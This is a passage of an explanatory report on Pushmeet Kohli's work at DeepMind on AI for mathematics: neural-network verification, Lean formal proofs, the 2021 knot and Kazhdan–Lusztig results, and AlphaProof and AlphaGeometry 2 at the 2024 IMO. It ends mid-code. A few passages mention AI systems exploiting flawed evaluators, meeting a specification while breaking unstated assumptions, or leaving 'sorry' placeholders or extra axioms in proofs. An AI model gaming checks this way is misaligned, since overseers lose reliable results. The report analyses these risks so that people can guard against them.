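# Pushmeet Kohli's Work on AI for Mathematics and Formally Checked Reasoning

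## Pushmeet Kohli and the argument for AI answers that can be checked

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who founded and leads the AI for Science programme at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The programme is best known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it has also worked on mathematics since 2018. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to produce text, can write long mathematical arguments, but a wrong argument often looks just like a right one. Kohli argues that people can trust an AI system's answer to the extent that something reliable can check it. Mathematics is the easiest field in which to try this because a proof is either valid or not, and there are mechanical ways to check.

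DeepMind has tried several forms of this approach in mathematics. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, mathematicians used neural networks to find patterns, which they then proved. In 2024 a system called AlphaProof wrote proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, and a computer program checked every step. In 2026 DeepMind applied AlphaProof Nexus to open research problems. Large teams did all of this work, and Kohli is one author among many.

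### From checking the network to checking the answer

Kohli started out in software verification, where researchers try to prove that a program does what its designers intended. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he traced this to a good teacher of automata theory in India and to a Microsoft Research internship that his department had nominated him for without telling him. He then did a doctorate in computer vision and went to Microsoft, where he spent nearly eleven years, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. He worked there on graphics and on Kinect, a camera system that tracks a player's body. Kohli joined DeepMind in 2017 and soon set up a team on the safety and reliability of AI systems.

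That team tried to do for neural networks what Kohli's old field does for ordinary programs. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) defined a bug as any behaviour that departs from a system's specification, or what the system is supposed to do. Their example was an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a sloth. Carefully calculated changes of at most 0.0078 to each pixel make the same classifier label the photograph a race car, with more than 99% confidence. Testing more photographs can't rule this out, because there are too many possible changes to try.

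So they handled all the changes at once. If every pixel may vary within a small range, one can work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could produce. For example, a unit that computes 2x − y, with x and y both between 0 and 1, always gives a value between −1 and 2. Those ranges determine the ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for "sloth" is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can make the network choose a different label. The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so the method sometimes fails to prove a property that holds, but any proof it does produce covers every input in the range.

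Kohli and colleagues conceded that such methods do not scale easily to modern networks, and they were writing about models far smaller than today's LLMs. Kohli's later work in mathematics mostly avoids that problem by checking the proof instead of the network that wrote it. The proof is much smaller and simpler, and checking it doesn't require understanding how the network works.

By 2019 Kohli was also running the science programme. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had encouraged him to set it up, as Kohli (2026) recalls in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay for *Daedalus*. He now holds two positions, according to his Google Research staff profile, *Pushmeet Kohli*. He is Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, where his unit now covers software and cybersecurity as well as the sciences.

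### Three ways to check a machine's mathematics

The oldest way to check a machine's answer is to have a mathematician read its proof line by line, or take a pattern it has found and prove it independently, as in the 2021 *Nature* work. Human graders also read the informal proofs (proofs in ordinary mathematical prose) that Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote for the 2025 IMO. People can check almost anything this way, including arguments that use new ideas, but they are slow and get tired, and a machine can produce text much faster than anyone can read it.

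A second way to check a machine's answer is to have a program score it. DeepMind built three systems that work this way, and Kohli co-authored the paper on each. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular grids of numbers used in most scientific computing. FunSearch (2023) had an LLM write short programs, ran each one, and kept those that scored best. AlphaEvolve (2025) does the same with whole algorithms and, unlike FunSearch, doesn't need a researcher to supply a template for the answer.

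FunSearch's best-known result shows how simple the scoring program can be. The cap set problem is to find how many points one can choose, when each coordinate can take three values, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best was 496. In this geometry, any two points determine exactly one third point on their line, so a checker can go through all 130,816 pairs, compute the third point for each, and confirm that it is not in the set. A laptop does this in a moment, and it makes no difference how the set was found.

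AlphaEvolve's most-quoted result works the same way. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. Each of the 48 multiplies a sum of entries from the first matrix by a sum of entries from the second, and the method then combines the products into the 16 entries of the answer. A program checks the method by multiplying everything out and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. One multiplication is a small saving, but it compounds when programmers apply the method to blocks inside larger matrices.

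The 48-multiplication method works for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1). Strassen's method, which needs 49, works over any number system, and in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor had already reached 47 in 2022. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli used the improvement from 49 to 48 as an example of a precise result, about which "there is no sort of arguing". He left out the number system, which is easy to do in conversation, but people need it to know exactly what was checked. Without it, the claim to a record is incomplete, and in arithmetic modulo 2 it is false.

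Kohli reports that in a first test on more than fifty open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A follow-up study with the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, which Kohli did not co-author, covered 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and found a better one for several.

But this kind of check can only show that an object exists. A valid set of 512 points proves that 512 is possible but doesn't show whether 513 is, and a recipe with 48 multiplications doesn't rule out one with 47. Most famous theorems state that no object of some kind exists or that something holds for every case, and these need a proof because no single object can establish them.

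### How Lean checks a proof

The third way is to write the proof as code and have software check it. The idea is older than modern AI: Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, starts its history with Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Software of this kind is called a proof assistant, and a proof written for it is a formal proof. AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus both use a proof assistant called Lean. Here is a complete theorem in it:

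```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem `add_swap` and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The word `by` marks the start of the proof. The proof, on the second line, cites a fact already in Lean's library, that the order of addition doesn't matter. If it cited the wrong fact, Lean would report an error and reject the theorem.

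Real proofs run to hundreds or thousands of lines and depend heavily on Mathlib, a volunteer-built library of well over 200,000 theorems. Without it, anyone proving something about prime numbers would first have to build much of the arithmetic. The method works most easily in fields that Mathlib covers well, where a formal proof can start near the frontier of research. In a thinly covered field, the author (human or machine) must first write the definitions.

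The result is trustworthy because of a small part of Lean called the kernel. Commands like `exact`, and far more elaborate ones that search for proofs automatically, all produce a fully spelled-out proof in which every step follows one of a short list of rules. The kernel checks those steps and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Even if an LLM guesses wildly or the automation is full of bugs, a false theorem gets through only if the kernel has a fault. Kernel faults do occasionally occur, which is one reason people have written independent programs to re-check Lean proofs.

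Lean will still accept the example file, with a warning, if someone replaces its second line with the single word `sorry`, a placeholder that means "assume this for now". Mathematicians use it all the time because it lets them lay out a long proof as a chain of smaller claims and fill in each one later, in any order. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) presents this style of work, in which people split a problem into chunks and reassemble the solved pieces with confidence, as a possible new area of research. But a file that compiles with a `sorry` does not prove the step that `sorry` stands in for. A careful reader can ask Lean to list every assumption behind a theorem, which will reveal any leftover `sorry` and any extra axiom an AI system has added.

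Lean's kernel has no access to what the author meant, so if the first line states something other than the intended question, Lean will still check a proof of the wrong statement. This is called misformalization, and it became a practical nuisance once AlphaProof Nexus began working through open problems in bulk.

### The argument, step by step

Kohli makes the general argument most fully in the Sequoia interview, which is mainly about AlphaEvolve. He starts from a weakness of the LLMs of 2025: "They don't have calibrated uncertainty." When a system is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Kohli contrasts LLMs with AlphaFold, which also makes mistakes but attaches a confidence to each prediction and is usually right when that confidence is high. He asks listeners to imagine a version of AlphaFold that was right 99% of the time but gave no warning about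 the rest. A biologist given a wrong structure would spend a year or two on it and then decide not to use the predictions.

If the model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, the system needs what Kohli calls an evaluator, meaning any procedure that scores or checks what the system proposes. He says an evaluator makes the tendency of LLMs to make things up useful, since in FunSearch "some of those hallucinations were, in fact, brilliant new insights". The model generates varied proposals, and the evaluator rejects the bad ones. A better model wastes fewer attempts, but the reason to believe the final answer is that it passed the evaluator's check.

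This approach depends heavily on the evaluator. Suppose an LLM finds a correct answer once in a thousand attempts, and the evaluator passes every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, about eleven answers will pass, and ten of those will be wrong. A system that searches for high scores may do worse, because it will tend to find wrong answers that the evaluator scores highly. Kohli says that AlphaEvolve "does not tire", and he means it as a strength, but this persistence also helps it find the errors in a flawed evaluator.

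Mathematics matters so much to Kohli's argument because the evaluator there can be exact. When he can count multiplications, he doesn't need either of the two usual substitutes, which are human ratings of whether an output seems good and scores from another LLM.

Outside mathematics, the evaluator is usually itself a model, such as a simulator that predicts whether a new material is stable, and somebody has to validate it. Kohli says the job would be done if the simulator were perfect, but otherwise someone has to check in a laboratory. GNoME, DeepMind's system for finding new materials, proposed 2.2 million of them and predicted that 380,000 were stable. Kohli acknowledges in the essay that chemists must still synthesize and test the promising ones. In the interview he names validation first among the bottlenecks for AI in science.

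Sometimes the evaluator is another copy of the same LLM. In Google's AI co-scientist, copies of Gemini propose research hypotheses, criticize them and judge them. Kohli reports that the proposals keep improving over days of computation, and guesses that Gemini may be better at recognizing good ideas than at producing them. He may well be right. In mathematics, too, checking a solution is often far easier than finding it. Still, a judge with the same training as the proposer will probably miss some of the same errors, and the hypotheses were then tested in laboratory experiments.

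In the *Daedalus* essay, Kohli makes a narrower and stronger claim about formal proof than he does about evaluators in general. He writes that LLMs that reason in ordinary language can hallucinate intermediate steps that look plausible but are wrong, and a long proof has many steps where this can happen. If the proof is in a formal language, a program called a kernel can verify the whole argument and catch a bad step in the middle that a score for the final answer would miss. The drawback, in his account, is a shortage of data, because people have written vastly more mathematics in prose than in Lean. AlphaProof dealt with the shortage through autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. This gave it a large supply of problems to train on.

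### Where nobody can write the specification

The obvious objection is that most tasks people give AI systems have no exact evaluator and never will. Lean cannot prove that a legal letter is persuasive or that a summary is fair. Two competent readers may disagree about either one without being mistaken, so more software would not remove the difficulty.

Kohli saw this early, telling Wiblin in 2019 that "you can only verify what you can specify." He thought specifying would be harder than verifying, and in Wiblin and Harris he gave the example of a car. If a car is described as a thing with four wheels that moves, a child on a four-wheeled scooter fits the description. People get by with such loose descriptions because they already share the concept, but he doubted that one could assume a machine shares it too.

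The problem has become more serious as the systems have improved. In the 2026 essay, Kohli describes a "specification problem" that scientists face when they work with AI agents. Unless they state the task extremely precisely, the agents tend to find a solution that breaks an assumption the scientists made but didn't write down. The answer is then useless even though the evaluator works correctly. Weaker systems rarely cause this problem because they have trouble meeting even the stated conditions.

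One reply is to write more specifications, as DeepMind did on a large scale for software in November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), with Kohli as last author, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Humans guided an agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them against the approved specification. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports "over three million". Nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

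That is a reduction of about 250 to one, and a real achievement. But what remains is still as long as a thick book, dense and technical, and a mistake in it could undermine the guarantee. The scope is also narrower than the headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging and leave out the rest of Signal's library. Cryptography is also about the most favourable kind of software for this approach, because its researchers have spent decades working out exact definitions of "secure", while no such definitions exist for a helpful tutor or a sound business plan.

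For outputs like those, one can hope only for partial checks. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, or that every figure in a summary appears in the original document. These checks are worth having because they catch some of the most embarrassing errors, but passing them falls far short of showing that the output is right. A reader who sees "checked" may trust the whole document when the check covered only one property of it.

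Mathematics doesn't fully escape the objection either. In the Sequoia interview, Kohli imagines AlphaEvolve returning several solutions that score equally well. He says the best would be the most elegant or the simplest to understand, but nobody has a crisp definition of either, and simplicity "is grounded in the human observer". Much of what mathematicians value in a proof also depends on human judgment. They want to understand why a result is true and what else the idea might be useful for, and a kernel's check provides neither.

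FunSearch's evaluator, for example, scored cap sets only by size. But because the LLM had produced a readable program rather than a list of points, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg could study how the program built its sets. He found symmetries in the problem that, by Kohli's account, nobody had recognized before.

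## The 2021 Nature paper on guiding mathematicians' intuition

A trained neural network is much harder to read than one of FunSearch's programs, because what it has learned is spread over many thousands of numbers. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) described a way to get a useful hint out of such a network. Mathematicians then turned the hint into a conjecture and proved what they could, and only their proofs made the results certain.

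The paper has fourteen authors, with Alex Davies first and Kohli last, just after Hassabis. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who oversaw the work. Three are mathematicians: András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford, and Geordie Williamson of Sydney. Two companion papers give the detailed proofs, and Kohli is not an author of either.

### From a suspicion to a conjecture

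Davies and colleagues explain the method with a well-known relation, Euler's formula for convex polyhedra. Their example uses four measurements of each polyhedron in a large collection: the number of vertices, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. Euler's formula gives the number of faces as edges minus vertices plus 2, so a cube has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6.

Suppose nobody knew the formula, but a mathematician suspected that a relation existed. The mathematician could train a network to predict the number of faces from the four measurements, then test it on solids left out of the training. If the network does better than chance, a relation probably exists, at least for solids like the ones in the sample. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against a relation, because the relation may be too complicated for that network to learn.

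The next step is attribution, which means measuring how much the network's predictions depend on each input. Davies and colleagues did this with calculus. They worked out how fast the network's error changes when one input changes slightly, and averaged the size of that effect over all the examples:

rᵢ = (1/|𝒳|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the error, xᵢ is the input being scored, and the sum runs over the examples x in the dataset 𝒳. In a network that had learned Euler's formula well, edges and vertices would score high, and volume and surface area would score close to zero. The mathematician would then have two quantities to consider instead of four, but would still have to guess the formula and prove it. The guess often fails, and the process starts again with different data.

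### Knots and the natural slope

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two drawings of the same knot can look completely different, so topologists rely on invariants, quantities that are the same for every drawing of a knot.

One of these is the signature, which comes from algebra. To compute it, topologists span the knot with a surface, record in a symmetric matrix how loops on that surface link with one another, and subtract the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones. The result is always an even integer. Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry (one with constant negative curvature), which gives it a definite volume and definite lengths. The team suspected that these measurements were related to the signature, although nobody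 had known of a connection.

They computed the invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and for about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. A fairly small network, with three layers of 300 units, correctly predicted the signature from the geometry for 78% of randomly sampled knots, against 25% for chance. Its wrong answers were all off by 2, the smallest possible error, since signatures are even.

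Attribution picked out three numbers, all describing the geometry close to the knot. On the surface of a thin tube around the knot, one loop, the meridian, goes once around the tube, and another, the longitude, runs along the knot's whole length. This surface is flat in the hyperbolic geometry, so a complex number can record the length and direction of each loop. The three numbers are the real and imaginary parts of the meridian's number, μ, and the longitude's number, λ, which is real. A new network given only these three did as well as the original.

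Nothing in the network's output said how to combine them. The mathematicians worked that out, and defined a new quantity that they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

where Re means the real part. It has a geometric meaning. Someone who leaves the meridian at a right angle and walks straight across the surface will eventually meet the meridian again, having travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the slope, and it need not be a whole number. When Davies and colleagues plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A linear model that used the slope alone also reached 78%.

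So they conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, σ(K), is never large compared with the knot's volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K would satisfy

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

This claim is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team found counterexamples among some 36,000 knots built specifically to break it. They made these knots by taking braids with four to six strands, repeating short patterns of twists in them, and joining the ends. Random sampling had missed the counterexamples in a few million tests because such knots are not typical.

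The theorem they went on to prove brings in another geometric quantity that attribution had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius. Roughly, this is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. There is a constant c such that, for any hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³

The correction makes the bound weak when the radius is small. At a radius of 0.1, the last factor is 1,000. Davies and colleagues report that very small values are uncommon in practice, even for knots of large volume. They also proved a version that uses short loops in place of the radius. Their data show that c must be at least 0.23392. They thought 0.3 might be enough, but that is also a conjecture.

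### Bruhat intervals and a formula

The other case comes from representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. Williamson was the mathematician on this case, and its objects are harder to picture.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be ordered in six ways. An arrow goes from one ordering to another whenever swapping two numbers moves the larger one in front of the smaller. The Bruhat interval between two orderings consists of every ordering on a path of arrows from one to the other. A path from 213 to 321 can go through 231 or 312, so this interval is a square. With nine numbers, the largest interval has 362,880 orderings, too many for anyone to build an intuition for it by looking.

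Each such pair of orderings also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which in several important cases governs how the basic building blocks of representation theory fit together. Mathematicians compute it with a complicated recurrence that uses the labels, meaning the ordering at each dot and the swap for each arrow. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that two intervals with the same shape always have the same polynomial, whatever their labels. If this combinatorial invariance conjecture is true, the polynomial can be calculated from the dots and arrows alone.

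The team trained a network to do that, designing it to resemble the known algorithms for labelled intervals. Its data included 24,322 structurally different intervals from the orderings of nine numbers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reports in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a critical review of the paper, that the network's accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on which coefficient of the polynomial it was predicting. Earlier mathematical work led the researchers to try giving it a particular part of the graph, and its accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

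Davies and colleagues then used attribution to find the points in each interval that mattered most to the prediction, and identified the swap that each arrow between those points represented. Swaps involving the first or last position appeared more often than expected, and swaps of neighbouring positions less often. The network had never received the labels identifying the swaps, and the pattern persisted when the team retrained it ten times. They write that they could not see at first why those swaps should be special.

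This led them to cut each interval into two pieces. One is a hypercube (the higher-dimensional version of a square or cube), formed by arrows of the special kind. The other has the same structure as an interval for one fewer number. They proved that every interval has such a standard decomposition and that a formula gives the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial directly from the pieces.

This theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, because finding the standard decomposition requires the labels. But an unlabelled interval can often be decomposed in other ways, and the formula still gave the right answer when the team tried those. They therefore conjectured that any hypercube decomposition works. If that's true, the labels are unnecessary and combinatorial invariance follows for orderings of any size. They checked this on all of the roughly 3 million intervals for up to seven numbers, and on more than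 130,000 structurally different ones for eight and nine. That is a lot of evidence, but the first knot conjecture also had a lot and turned out to be false.

### Davis's objection

Davis questions how much credit the network deserves. He doesn't dispute either theorem, and he says he is not an expert in knot theory or representation theory.

He breaks the knot project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning, which showed that a relation existed and that three of about a dozen inputs accounted for it. He thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough for a problem with so few inputs and nearly three million examples. He seems to be right about the knots. Many older methods handle curved relationships, though a straight-line fit to the raw measurements might well have missed a ratio like λ/μ.

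Davis grants that the network did much more for the representation theory result, where the inputs are enormous graphs and older statistical methods would not have worked. He also agrees that attribution gave the mathematicians something they had not anticipated. Still, he regards this as experimental mathematics, in which people have used computers for decades to find out which conjectures are worth pursuing. He would also like to know how many ways of presenting the graphs the team tried before one worked, to judge how much searching the network saved.

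He objects most strongly to the phrase "guiding intuition". He argues that having an intuition for something in mathematics means finding that it makes sense without step-by-step calculation, and that no teacher tries to give students that feeling by telling them a pattern holds in some percentage of millions of examples. The network indicated which features seemed important, which he writes "is not to be sneezed at, but it should not be exaggerated."

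The mathematicians credit the networks with a larger role. In the *Nature* paper, Juhász, Lackenby and their co-authors write that the network's results led the two mathematicians to the three measurements, and that they found the slope only afterwards. They call it surprising that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed in a heavily studied field. Williamson and four DeepMind researchers published the details of the other result in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022). In a passage quoted in Automathon's *Machines for Math*, they say they discovered the formula while trying to understand the trained models.

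Davis points out that everyone involved had a reason to play up the AI, because the AI made the work famous. That's fair, but it doesn't make their account wrong, and he accepts it for the purposes of his review. The two sides agree on most of the facts. The network gave the mathematicians some intuition in the sense of where to look, but they had to work out for themselves why the result holds, which they did when they wrote the proofs.

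### What became of the conjecture

Other mathematicians later worked with the hypercubes. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz used them in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) to prove invariance for one class of intervals. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024) proves the conjecture by Blundell and colleagues, which is named after their initials, for intervals that start from the unshuffled order. In 2026 Barkley, Gaetz and Thomas Lam proved that one coefficient of the polynomial depends only on the interval's shape, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*.

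Williamson returned to Bruhat intervals with Jordan Ellenberg and three other colleagues, looking for intervals with a large "d-invariant", a measure of how complicated an interval is. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, in October 2025 Ellenberg asked Adam Wagner at DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve, a newer system that evolves programs by scoring them, on the problem overnight. The system produced about 50 lines of Python. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of items was a power of 2, the program shrank to about five lines, short enough to analyse by hand.

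Each interval it built was entirely a hypercube, like the square between 213 and 321 but far larger. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told the magazine. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, proved that the pattern continues beyond the sizes AlphaEvolve had tried. For n items, with n a power of 2, the hypercube's dimension grows in proportion to n log n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Kohli is not among the five authors. Once again people proved a result from an example a machine had supplied, but this time they had a short program to study and didn't need attribution to interpret it.

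Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the older methods took a "real engineering effort" and were extremely difficult for a mathematician without a machine learning background. He can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken two weeks in about 2024, though he adds that most of these experiments fail. This comparison doesn't measure the change since the *Nature* paper, which came out in 2021.

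Combinatorial invariance is probably no longer an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics written by an internal model, including a proof of the conjecture. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, had been working towards the same goal, and they defend their approach as interesting "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof." A proof of invariance would not automatically establish the more specific statement that every hypercube decomposition gives the right polynomial. A stronger form of invariance concerns smaller pieces of the intervals, called flipclasses. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) proved a first substantial case of it in November and describes the general question as unsettled.

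## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

People wrote all the proofs in the work on knots and Bruhat intervals, but AlphaProof writes its own in Lean, so nobody has to read them to know they are valid. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at that year's IMO, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

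DeepMind announced the result that month but published the full method only in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues. Kohli is the second-last of the paper's 39 authors. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran led AlphaProof's development, with Kohli and David Silver as advisors. Kohli was also one of four people who managed the whole project.

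### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

People build a proof in Lean with commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays the available facts and the goals that remain. AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. The position is what Lean displays, each move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals are left. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

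A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in the current position, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematical text. It then trained the network to imitate human Lean users, using about 300,000 examples from Mathlib that each pair a position with the tactic a person used there.

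The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof builds a tree of possibilities. Each branch is a tactic that Lean has run without an error, and it leads to a new position with branches of its own. To choose which branch to explore, AlphaProof adapts a formula from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. From position s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

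Q is high when the proof looks nearly finished. If the estimate is k more steps, Q is 0.99 to the power k − 1, which is 1 for a single step and about 0.5 for 70 steps. In the second term, π is the probability the network gives to the tactic, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries from that position. The term is large for a promising tactic that the search has barely explored, and it shrinks as the search tries that tactic more often. The settings c and τ control how much the search explores.

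Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs. AlphaProof then concentrates on the one that looks hardest, because the whole attempt fails if any part does.

### Eighty million practice problems

Too few problems were written in Lean, so the team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's LLMs, to translate informal problems into Lean, a task called autoformalization. They started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. When a problem had an expert translation, AlphaProof tried to prove that Gemini's translation was equivalent to it, and the team added those it proved equivalent to Gemini's training data. The team eventually turned about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million Lean statements by keeping many different translations of each problem.

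Many of these translations were wrong. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems before the 2024 contest, the translator got 60% right with one answer each, and only a third of the combinatorics problems. But a wrong translation can still be a good exercise. If the original problem is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the translation leaves out the word "odd", the new statement is false, since 1 + 2 = 3, and AlphaProof can earn its reward by disproving it. A wrong translation is a serious problem only when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

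During training, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The program gave priority to new statements and those AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, and it allowed a longer search after each failure. The network then learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took about 100,000 more. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most university groups.

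AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof practises on these and keeps retrying the original. For a problem about all real numbers, it might first learn to solve it for the integers. Many of the variants are probably useless, but the copy learns only from proofs that Lean has accepted.

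The gains are large but require a lot of computation. The table shows AlphaProof's results on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates.

| Average computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
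| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used a thousand times as much computing in the last row as in the second and solved about 15% more of the IMO problems. Even then, it solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra.

### AlphaGeometry 2

Mathlib lacked some of the definitions needed to state many olympiad geometry problems, so DeepMind used a different system for those. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with its own geometry language, in which `cong a b c d` means that the lengths AB and CD are equal. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to the given facts until it can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't proved the goal, a language model trained on about 300 million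 machine-generated theorems proposes auxiliary points, which aren't in the original problem, and the engine tries again. For the 2024 geometry problem, the model proposed a point E on the line BI that made AEB a right angle. This created the similar triangles that the engine needed, and the system solved the problem in 19 seconds.

Lean plays no part in these proofs, so their correctness depends on the engine's own code. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) warns that programming mistakes in the first AlphaGeometry may have produced erroneous proofs, and its team had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand. They also found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of 30 past problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved, so the extra points often don't need to be chosen carefully. AlphaGeometry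 2 solved all 30. Kohli is not an author of either AlphaGeometry paper. Trinh, Wu and colleagues wrote the first, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), and Chervonyi and colleagues, who wrote the second, thank him for discussions and support.

### Four problems out of six

AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6 in algebra and Problem 2 in number theory. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

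Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the 2024 problem selection committee, graded the solutions by the official rules and gave each the full seven points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Students can earn a point or two for partial progress, and one such point on either combinatorics problem would have been enough for gold, but the systems earned nothing for unfinished work.

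Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand after the organizers released them. AlphaProof then took two to three days on each problem it solved.

### Problem 1 in prose and in Lean

Problem 1 asks for every real number a such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊a⌋ + ⌊2a⌋ + … + ⌊na⌋

is divisible by n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so ⌊2.7⌋ is 2 and ⌊−0.5⌋ is −1.

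With a = 2 there is nothing to round, and the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always divisible by n. With a = 1 the sum for n = 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd, so 1 fails. A few more attempts suggest that the answer is the even integers, but trying values can't prove it. For example, 2.001 passes for every n up to 999 and fails at 1,000.

A short informal proof starts by writing a as an even integer 2k plus a remainder r, with r greater than −1 and at most 1. The even part contributes kn(n + 1) to the sum, which n divides, so only r matters. If r is 0, a is even and works. If r is 1, the terms from r for n = 2 add up to 3, which is not divisible by 2, so a fails.

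If r lies strictly between 0 and 1, the terms ⌊r⌋, ⌊2r⌋, … are all 0 until some multiple mr first reaches 1. The first m terms then add up to 1, which m doesn't divide because m is at least 2. If r lies between −1 and 0, the terms are all −1 until some multiple mr first drops below −1, where the term is −2. The first m terms then add up to −(m + 1), which m doesn't divide either. This leaves only the even integers.

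In Lean, the problem and its answer can take this shape:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {a : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
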